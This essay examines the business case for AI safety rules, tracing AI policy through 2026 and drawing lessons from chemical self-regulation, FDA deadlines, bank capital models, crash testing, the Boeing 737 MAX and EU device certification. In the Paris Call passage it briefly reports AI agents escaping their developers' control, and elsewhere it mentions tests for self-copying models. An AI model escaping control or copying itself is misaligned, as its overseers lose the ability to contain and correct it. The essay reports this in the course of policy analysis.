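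Anthropic's letters led to amendments that made SB 1047 less able to stop a company before any harm occurred. But the amendments may also have improved the bill's chances, and they led one of the few developers willing to speak for it to do so. Two years later, Amodei asked for much more than Anthropic had been willing to accept in 2024. He now wants qualified third parties to test every model above a certain size for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block or reverse a release. He compares this to US aircraft regulation, and says the risks are clear enough to justify it now but weren't in 2024.

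The Trump administration asked for advice on a national AI plan in early 2025, and most of the large developers replied. OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would shield companies from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules, and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test models for threats to national security. All three wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster.

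In these disputes, the people who defended new duties by appealing to trust were mostly officials, such as the European Commission in 2020 and Newsom when he signed SB 53. Companies that wanted weaker duties usually argued that rules cost too much, slowed innovation or helped China, and seldom used the idea that safety speeds adoption. But that idea left defenders with little to say in reply, because they had already agreed that adoption was a large part of the rules' purpose.

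### From the G7 to the Paris Call

International statements rarely create legal duties, but they show which arguments governments are willing to endorse together. In 2018, innovation ministers from the Group of Seven (G7), seven large, rich democracies, issued a statement on AI that linked trust with adoption. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers that recommended tests for biological threats and for models that copy themselves. In their 2025 statement on "AI for Prosperity", G7 leaders promised to speed up adoption and help small businesses overcome their uncertainty. Kraus found that the statement didn't contain the word "safety".

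The 2025 statement didn't cancel the code of conduct, so developers could keep following it, but the code lost political support. Kraus blames the Trump administration first, then competition with China, lobbying, and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. The G7's history fits this account better than the idea that talk of adoption gradually weakened talk of safety. G7 ministers were enthusiastic about adoption in 2018, yet the G7 became more cautious in 2023. Its leaders seem to have responded to events, first the shock of ChatGPT and then a new American president.

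Other changes in 2025 were similar. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer work on bias. The US renamed its own institute and also gave it the task of resisting foreign regulation that burdened American technology. NATO planned to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted "some acquisition and procedural risks" to do so.

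By September 2026, after a summer of serious incidents, governments and companies were making safety commitments again. On 29 September, President Trump agreed on a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its main elements as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The commitment is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, quotes a description of it as "morally binding" and concludes that the US will continue to let large developers regulate themselves.

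Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the trust argument at the event, speaking of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord did not remove any existing duty, and if the companies carry out the audits, they will be doing more than most of them had promised before. The accord could still weaken safeguards indirectly if Congress decides that a voluntary promise has made a law unnecessary. It could also strengthen them, because the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force.

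Outsiders also need to know what standard the government itself applies, since an unpublished standard can't do much for public trust. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published a coalition letter asking the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models, so that Congress could use it when writing binding rules. The signatories also argued that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews.

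In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, while the US, China, Google and Meta were not. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. Sharing alerts could be useful soon, because a company that learns how a rival's agents escaped can check its own. The testing promise is weaker, because a company can decide that testing isn't appropriate for the model it most wants to release.

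## Statistical studies of older regimes: chemicals, drug review, bank capital and crash tests

The Paris Call is too new for anyone to measure its effects. The American chemical industry made a similar promise in 1989. US plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so economists could later check whether the companies that made the promise polluted less. There are comparable records for drug review, bank lending and car crashes. Most of this research measures how firms and regulators respond to deadlines, costs and ratings. It therefore tests the incentives behind the business case for safety, but provides much less evidence about the effect of making that case.

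### The chemical industry's attempt to win back trust

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to polls cited in King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. Most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, so a careful firm lost trust when a careless one had an accident. Jennifer Nash studied environmental codes like the chemical industry's and found that trade associations had imposed them only in industries that the public or the government distrusted.

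The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, responded with a self-regulation programme called Responsible Care. The association wanted its members to become safer and cleaner, and expected this to improve public opinion. The idea had begun in Canada a few years earlier. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted a version of it by 2000.

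Every member of the American association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to organise these practices but set no targets for the results. The pollution code, for example, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it expelled nobody for this in the programme's first decade.

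In 2000, King and Lenox published the first large test of the programme. They followed about 1,500 chemical firms, with 3,606 plants, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that amount.

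Members polluted more than other firms of their size and type to begin with. They were also bigger and better known, so they had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members on the relative score. In absolute terms, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points once the programme began, compared with about 2 for members. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction even though the programme may have contributed nothing to it.

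The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than the evidence that it didn't help. When King and Lenox compared each firm's record before and after it joined or left, members' slower improvement was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left in those years, so this comparison used little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier at the start.

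Companies also chose whether to join, so the programme would look better than it was if they joined when they were about to clean up anyway, and worse if they joined because they were in trouble. To deal with this, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for something that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If officials in New Jersey press Dow to clean up a plant in that state, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, since Dow has to do some of the work anyway. That pressure shouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for reasons like this then differ from similar plants in how much they pollute, membership is the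 likely cause.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger applied this method to 3,278 plants observed between 1988 and 2001 and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline. The earlier draft found a smaller increase, and only in some versions of the analysis, so the evidence that membership failed to reduce pollution is stronger than the evidence that it raised it.

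### Fewer accidents but no less pollution

The same two economists also studied accidents that killed someone or sent at least three people to hospital. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), they estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

That number needs some caution, because members had more accidents than non-members. Slides for a talk by the two economists, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, give 1.59 a year per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for non-members. According to their model, members ran more dangerous plants and would have had about 4.3 without the programme. That estimate was based on only 304 accidents and was statistically significant only at the looser 10% level. A simpler method, which matches members with similar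 non-members, also suggests that the programme helped, but it gives a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

| | Pollution | Serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Sample, 1988–2001 | 3,278 plants | 2,963 plants |
| Estimated effect of membership | 15.9% more | 69.3% fewer, or far less of a reduction with matching |
| Main way to improve | New equipment or a redesigned process | Closer attention from managers |
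| Who gains most from improvement | People near the plant | The company and its workers |

Both results can be right because the programme left companies free to decide where to put their effort. Preventing accidents was cheap and profitable. A company could do a lot by having its senior managers audit safety and correct mistakes, and its workers had every reason to cooperate. This avoided lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and damage to the company's own property, which averaged $26 million per accident according to the slides. Cutting pollution usually meant buying equipment, and since the law didn't limit several of the chemicals, a company might get nothing in return. In the earlier example, accident prevention corresponds to safeguard A and pollution control to safeguard B.

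This is some of the best evidence for the theory, because the companies, the years and the public promise were the same for both outcomes. It doesn't show that talk of trust caused companies to neglect pollution, since companies outside the programme had the same reasons to prevent explosions first.

The programme may still have achieved its commercial aim. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after Bhopal than before, and that this harm decreased once the industry had formed Responsible Care. Fading memories of Bhopal may also explain the decrease. But if the programme was responsible, its members were partly protected from each other's bad publicity during the same years in which they cut pollution no faster than their competitors.

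### What outside certification changed

Outsiders found it hard to learn what members were doing. The industry had promised to make its safety and environmental policies public, so in 1992 campaigners telephoned 192 member plants with nine questions about them. Only 58% responded, and few of those answered every question. When the campaigners tried again in 1998, only a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). Peer review, introduced in 1996, had apparently made no difference.

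The association then tightened the rules, approving compulsory certification by outside bodies in 2002. The requirement applied from 2005, and members had to renew their certification every three years. An industry spokesman told the Duke Chronicle that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme included outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King later wrote that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme live up to its promise (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*). Here the wish for public trust strengthened a safeguard, but only after independent researchers had used government data to show that the original version wasn't working.

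Li and colleagues compared accidents at member and non-member plants before and after certification began, and found no significant effect. The published version, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, also found none, with a smaller sample. The effect on pollution seems to have been different. Li and colleagues cite early results from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, who found that members cut their pollution by more than non-members after certification became compulsory. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna published the research in 2019 as *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, with data on 821 plants.

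Li and colleagues think that companies were already preventing accidents out of self-interest, so an auditor had little to add, though other explanations are possible. If they are right, independent checks are most useful for safeguards that companies wouldn't adopt out of self-interest. Li and colleagues also found that membership itself no longer reduced accidents significantly between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

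### Paying for faster drug reviews

Customers played almost no part in the case of drug review. In the 1980s, drug companies and patient groups complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve new medicines. Congress responded in 1992 with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which charged companies fees so the FDA could hire reviewers and make decisions faster.

The law came with deadlines that required the FDA to decide on 90% of applications within six months for priority drugs and twelve months, later ten, for the rest. If it missed these targets, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. By 2008 fees covered about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. The standard for approval stayed the same, and the FDA could meet a deadline by rejecting a drug, but part of its budget now depended on deciding quickly.

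The deadlines clearly changed when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, analysed 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Once the law was in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline, that likelihood fell to about a twelfth of its peak. Reviews before 1993 had no such peak. Approvals of other drugs bunched in the twelfth month until Congress moved the deadline to ten months in 1997, and then bunched in the tenth.

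Whether the rush made drugs less safe is more controversial. In March 2008, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, first reported that it did, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*. Of the drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline, 14% were later withdrawn or needed a "black box", its most serious warning label, compared with 3% of the others.

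The FDA said it could not reproduce these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, its deputy director of drug evaluation, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline (Fierce Pharma, *On-deadline drug data disputed*). Carpenter and his co-authors counted fewer than a third, so the two sides must have measured approval times differently. The FDA's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near the deadline, but the difference was not statistically significant (CTV News, *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*). Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation, said the FDA "won't approve a drug if we are not ready".

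In July, Carpenter admitted that the study had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had also missed many. He released his raw data and a 151-page memo. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others (KFF Health News, *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*). The gap had narrowed only slightly, but these percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few mistakes in either direction could change it substantially.

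The 2012 study covered a longer period and used more detailed data on 337 drugs. It adjusted for the disease, the novelty of the treatment and the company's experience. A drug approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5% risk to about 15%, close to the corrected figures from 2008.

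Reviewers probably take longer over a drug with worrying side effects, so risky drugs might pile up near the deadline even if nobody rushed the reviews, and these adjustments may have missed that. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing drugs approved near the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before the law existed, and still found a difference. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study omitted obvious confounding factors and used data with clear errors. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also written the agency's 2008 response. The effect on timing is well established, but the effect on safety is plausible and still disputed.

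Even if deadlines did some harm, the law could have saved more people than it hurt, because patients also die waiting for drugs. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access saved 180,000 to 310,000 life-years (a life-year is one extra year of life for one person). They calculated that patients lost at most about 56,000 life-years to unsafe drugs, which they called an extreme upper bound. On these figures, the law saved at least 124,000 life-years overall.

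The gain is less certain than that suggests. The estimate of harm covers only drugs that companies later withdrew, so it leaves out people hurt by drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. It is also sensitive to how one counts the harm from a single popular drug. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx just before its review deadline, and the drug left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. David Graham of the FDA and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If each case shortened a life by even one year, the harm from Vioxx alone would exceed Philipson and colleagues' upper bound. But the FDA might have approved Vioxx even after a slower review, in which case the deadline caused very little of this harm.

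Much of the benefit may also have come from the money rather than the deadlines. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and Smith, 2003) found that every 100 extra FDA staff shortened reviews by 3.3 months, and that the amount of funding seemed to matter much more than whether it came from industry. In 2008, Carpenter argued for relying more on extra staff than on deadlines (KFF Health News, *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*). The FDA began following the deadlines less strictly that spring. A regulator can therefore review drugs faster without strict deadlines if it has the money for enough reviewers.

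### Banks that measured their own risk

Bank regulators offered a commercial reward for safety more openly. A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly its shareholders' money and absorbs losses before they reach depositors or taxpayers. The first international agreement on capital, made in Basel in 1988, required the same 8% for a loan to any ordinary company, however risky. Basel II, published in 2004, let banks with approved internal models estimate the risk themselves. The Basel Committee wanted banks to manage risk better, so it deliberately gave them an incentive to adopt the more advanced methods. A bank that did so could usually hold somewhat less capital.

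Suppose a bank lends €100 million to companies, and its model estimates that each has a 2% chance of defaulting within a year. Under the Basel II formula, with its standard assumptions about the length of the loans and the losses on default, the bank needs about €9.2 million of capital. If the model's estimate is 1%, the bank needs only €7.4 million. A bank with €1 billion of capital could then make about €13.5 billion of these loans instead of €10.9 billion. The bank can make these extra loans whether the true risk is 1% or 2%, so it has as much reason to build a model that understates the risk as one that correctly shows the risk is lower.

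Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of individual German loans to see which kind of model banks had built. German banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so some loans were under internal models while others still followed the standard rules. Loans under the models had lower reported default risk than the others but defaulted more often. In an earlier version of the paper, the economists found that the models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, a large error when the risk being estimated is only a few per cent.

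The 2008 financial crisis could explain some of the underestimates, because almost nobody forecast the defaults that followed. But the crisis affected loans under both systems, and the underestimates were larger at banks that had more to gain from them. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans that their models rated as safer, which suggests that the people setting rates knew about the risk. Large banks could afford the models, and they expanded their lending by taking business from smaller ones.

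As with drug deadlines, this is evidence about incentives, which can have this effect without anyone arguing that safeguards build trust. The capital requirement remained in place and looked more sophisticated than before, but the banks supplied the number that determined how strict it was. AI companies are in a similar position when they test whether their own models have crossed a threshold. The main difference is that banks eventually report how many borrowers default, so researchers could check the banks' models afterwards. An AI company that underestimates the chance that its model helps someone make a weapon may not learn of its mistake until a disaster happens.

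In 2017 the Basel Committee limited how far a bank could lower its capital requirement by using its own models. The bank's total requirement would have to be at least 72.5% of the requirement under the standard approach. For the €100 million of loans above, a standard requirement of 8% is €8 million, and 72.5% of that is €5.8 million. The floor would therefore not affect the bank that reports a 1% risk instead of 2%, at least if the rest of its lending looked similar. Because the floor restricts only the most extreme underestimates, supervisors still have to catch the ordinary ones.

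### Cars built for the test

Car safety is probably the best example of a commercial reward that worked. The US government has published crash-test results since the late 1970s, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, began rating cars in its own frontal crash test in 1995. Buyers could then compare models, and manufacturers advertised good results. Economists recommend publishing such information when buyers can't judge quality themselves. The insurers who fund the institute also save money when fewer people get hurt.

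The institute has since compared its ratings with real crashes. It found that drivers of cars rated "good" in its original frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor". For its side-impact test, drivers of "good" cars were 70% less likely to die in a crash on the driver's side. Careful people may be more likely to buy highly rated cars, which would exaggerate these figures, but a car's structure also strongly affects whether its driver survives a crash.

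In 2012 the institute introduced a harder test, in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, as when a car clips a tree or a pole. Only three of the first eleven cars it tested earned one of the top two ratings. By 2016, thirteen manufacturers had responded by changing the structure of 97 models, though no law required them to. Most of the redesigned models earned a good rating.

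The institute then ran the same crash on the passenger's side, which it had never rated. It tested seven small sport utility vehicles with good ratings on the driver's side. Only one, the Hyundai Tucson, would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side. The worst was a 2015 Toyota RAV4, in which the barrier pushed about 13 inches farther into the passenger's side than into the driver's. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened only the side the test measured.

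Passengers were probably no worse off than before 2012, because manufacturers had added protection on the driver's side without removing any from the passenger's side. The harm was that buyers could easily assume a good rating applied to the whole car. A parent who chose a car for its rating could not have known that it protected the driver much better than a teenager in the passenger seat.

The gap began to close once the institute announced that it would rate the passenger's side. In the first official ratings, in 2017, ten of thirteen midsize cars earned a good rating. These were different models from the seven tested in 2016, so the two results aren't a clean before-and-after comparison. But the institute also made passenger protection a condition of its highest award from 2018, and Toyota's redesigned 2019 RAV4 earned a good rating on that side too.

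Passengers are usually the driver's family or friends, so buyers care about protecting them once they can see the difference between vehicles. Pedestrians are a harder case. The institute reported in 2023 that pickups, vans and sport utility vehicles with bonnets more than 40 inches high were about 45% more likely to kill a pedestrian they hit than cars with low, sloping fronts. A lower bonnet doesn't benefit the buyer, and a vehicle with a high one can have an excellent rating for protecting its occupants.

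Ratings can still help outsiders if the organisation that writes the test includes them in it. The institute began rating automatic brakes that detect pedestrians in 2019, and later found that cars with these brakes hit pedestrians about 27% less often than cars without them. It found no benefit on unlit roads at night, however. It had run its tests in daylight, and has since added one in the dark.

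## Official inquiries and case histories: aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants

The crash tests showed that some carmakers had strengthened only one side of their cars, but they didn't show who decided this or why. Official investigators can sometimes find out, because they can demand internal emails and question the people who wrote them. The US Congress did this after two new Boeing airliners crashed within five months.

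### Why Boeing's own staff certified its aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new airliner before airlines can fly it. The agency has never had enough engineers to examine everything, and federal officials have used private inspectors since at least 1927. Many were individual specialists whom the government appointed and supervised directly. Under the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), qualified companies could set up units of their own employees to manage this work. An engineer in Boeing's unit was paid by Boeing but legally represented the FAA.

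The FAA defended the programme, saying it expected delegation to "reduce the time and cost" of certification and to improve safety by letting its own staff concentrate on the most critical work. It denied relaxing any safety requirement or introducing "any type of self-certification". GAMA (2005), a trade group for aircraft manufacturers, called the rule a "win-win situation" that would help bring newer and safer products to market sooner.

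Of the 36 organisations and people who commented on the proposal, 14 opposed it, including two aviation unions. One opponent warned that the FAA would do less technical checking and that safety would eventually suffer. The FAA replied that approvals by company units were as good as its own. This was reasonable, since a Boeing engineer probably knows a Boeing aircraft better than a visiting official does. But the plan could improve safety only if the FAA could tell which work was critical.

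The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how much certification work the FAA delegated to Boeing. Boeing had about 1,500 representatives, while the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, roughly half of them engineers. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013, and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a Boeing survey that month, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

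### MCAS, from classification to training

In 2011, facing competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus, Boeing decided to put larger engines on its existing 737 because it thought it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the engines higher and further forward, which made the nose tend to rise too far in some manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to make the re-engined plane, the 737 MAX, handle like earlier 737s.

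If the FAA judged the two aircraft similar enough, airlines could retrain their 737 pilots with a short computer course instead of sending them to a simulator. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest a discount of at least $1 million on each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest eventually had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

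In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of Boeing's FAA representatives knew about the test. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that any of them did.

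The following year, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. According to the minutes of their meeting, if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be a greater certification and training impact". One of Boeing's FAA representatives agreed with the plan. The description was technically defensible, because MCAS was part of the speed trim system. But neither Boeing nor the FAA classified MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny.

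The FAA initially kept the safety documents for MCAS for its own review but later delegated them to Boeing, contrary to its 2005 promise that delegation would free its staff for the most critical work. According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), an international panel concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it properly, partly because of its own "limited involvement".

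In 2015 a Boeing representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Each aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing kept that design. On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a change that let MCAS move the tail further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the change. The House committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

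After redesigning MCAS, Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. The chief project engineer, who had approved the redesign, later told investigators that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. None of the programme's engineers reported directly to him.

From 2014, Boeing advertised that existing 737 pilots would not need simulator training to fly the 737 MAX. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally accepted computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours. Some foreign airlines asked for simulator training anyway, and Boeing's chief technical pilot talked at least one of them out of it. He wrote to a colleague in 2017 that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

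Some airlines wanted more pilot training as an extra safeguard, and Boeing discouraged them. It was selling the MAX partly on the promise that pilots would not need more training, and it also had the Southwest contract to protect. The business case for safety would have led us to expect Boeing to sell the training gladly.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 made MCAS push the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed and MCAS brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing 157 people.

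### Was delegation to blame?

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Boeing disputes part of their account. The company told the committee that its employees had repeatedly identified MCAS by name to the FAA and to customers, and had described it as new. But in a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided on training. A jury acquitted one of them, the chief technical pilot, of fraud in 2022.

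The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) is more restrained. An independent safety expert chaired the panel, and its other 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel found that the FAA had followed its process for approving changes to an existing aircraft, but that this process did not adequately address how the changes worked together. It warned that an aircraft can comply with every applicable rule and still be unsafe. It also suggested that poor communication might partly explain why nobody dealt with the risks of a more aggressive MCAS. It did not say whether delegation was a good idea in general. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) says the panel also found that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

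The argument that delegation was both faster and safer came before the weakening, and the FAA gave it as an official reason, so it passes two of the tests for whether an argument caused a change. But the FAA also had reason to delegate because its workload had grown much faster than its staff. A simpler explanation for the decisions about MCAS itself is that Boeing wanted to compete with Airbus and avoid the cost of simulator training, and the people who might have objected worked for Boeing.

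### What Congress and the FAA changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but added several constraints. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without the pilot's command. The FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates its review of a critical design feature. It must also approve new representatives individually, and it can fine managers who interfere with their work. If these rules had existed in 2012, Boeing would have found it much harder to keep the 10-second test to itself.

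When the FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020, after 346 people had died, it also required the simulator training that Boeing had resisted.

The law set up a panel to review how manufacturers were using delegation. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing had made it harder for managers to retaliate against its FAA representatives, but that managers could still do so through pay and layoffs. A month earlier, a plug covering an unused door opening had blown out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the bolts meant to hold it in place. This was a manufacturing failure, so it does not show that the new certification rules had failed. The FAA responded by limiting MAX production to 38 aircraft a month, and Boeing's managers could not waive that limit.

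The FAA has since loosened some of its controls. After the crashes it had stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA doing the work in alternate weeks. The FAA said this would give its inspectors more time to watch production, much the same argument it made in 2005. The argument is stronger this time because the FAA inspects half of the work itself and can compare its results with Boeing's. In October it also raised the limit on MAX production to 42 a month. Boeing entered 2026 with more freedom than it had in 2024, but under tighter rules than when it designed the MAX.

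### A safety check that is also a pass to the market

In Europe, the manufacturer of a medical device chooses the body that checks it. A device needs a CE mark to be sold in the European Union, and a single mark allows sale in every member state. For riskier devices, such as hip replacements, a certifier called a notified body must first confirm that the manufacturer has met the EU's requirements. National authorities license these certifiers, but most are private. The EU's AI Act uses similar certifiers for some high-risk systems.

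Supporters of the European system said that it brought new treatments to patients sooner than the American one, in which the FDA judges devices itself. *Notified bodies* (Cohen, 2012) reports that speakers in a US congressional debate variously described the European system as "slick and efficient" and "opaque and patchy". A certifier that rejected a device could lose the customer to a competitor. There were more than 70 certifiers, and their standards varied, according to Medindia's *Joint Study Finds EU Agencies Responsible for Safety of Medical Devices*.

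In 2012 reporters from the Daily Telegraph and the BMJ, a medical journal, tested this system by inventing a hip implant based on a metal-on-metal hip that its manufacturer had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. Posing as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer, they presented it to 14 certifiers in five countries and asked for price quotations. The journalists concluded that some certifiers were "more interested in attracting business than safeguarding patients" (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012).

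*Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes a search that led to an office block in Seoul, where an organisation offered to certify implants for Europe. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that the Telegraph accused certifiers of advising on how to present foreign products as locally made. Mesh Medical Device News Desk quotes Cohen as saying that many certifiers described themselves as "cheap and fast" and that few devices failed to win approval.

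The investigation is good evidence of how certifiers competed for customers, but weaker evidence of how they judged devices, because a salesperson may welcome an enquiry about a product that the firm's engineers would later reject. Few failures could also mean that manufacturers correct problems during the review. Outsiders would need to see the evidence behind approved devices to settle this, but Britain's regulator refused to say what data manufacturers had submitted because it considered them commercially confidential. In the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ's *Medical Implants* (2012), researchers told a parliamentary committee that the lack of clinical data before approval was a serious weakness.

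### The breast implants that passed inspection

Patients had already learned that a certificate could mean little. For most of the 2000s, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system. As many as 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants.

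According to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial gel. During those years TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The court ruled that the law did not generally require certifiers to do either, or to make surprise visits, unless they had reason to suspect a problem.

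French officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after an unusual number of implants had ruptured. They took the implants off the market. PIP went bankrupt, and a court sentenced its founder to four years in prison. A French appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent, although Germany's highest civil court had rejected a patient's claim against it in 2017.

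A public inspector could also have missed a deliberate fraud, so the case does not show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP was paying it. But the FDA, which didn't depend on PIP for business, had found serious faults at its factory in 2000. It sent PIP a warning letter about how the company made its saltwater-filled implants, a different product from the one in this case.

The EU responded with a new Medical Device Regulation in 2017, which applied from May 2021. Certifiers must now visit each manufacturer of higher-risk devices unannounced at least once every five years. Manufacturers need better clinical evidence, and experts outside the certifier review that evidence for some of the riskiest implants. National authorities and the European Commission also assess the certifiers more strictly. Manufacturers still choose and pay their certifier, so the incentive that the BMJ and Telegraph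 had criticised remains.

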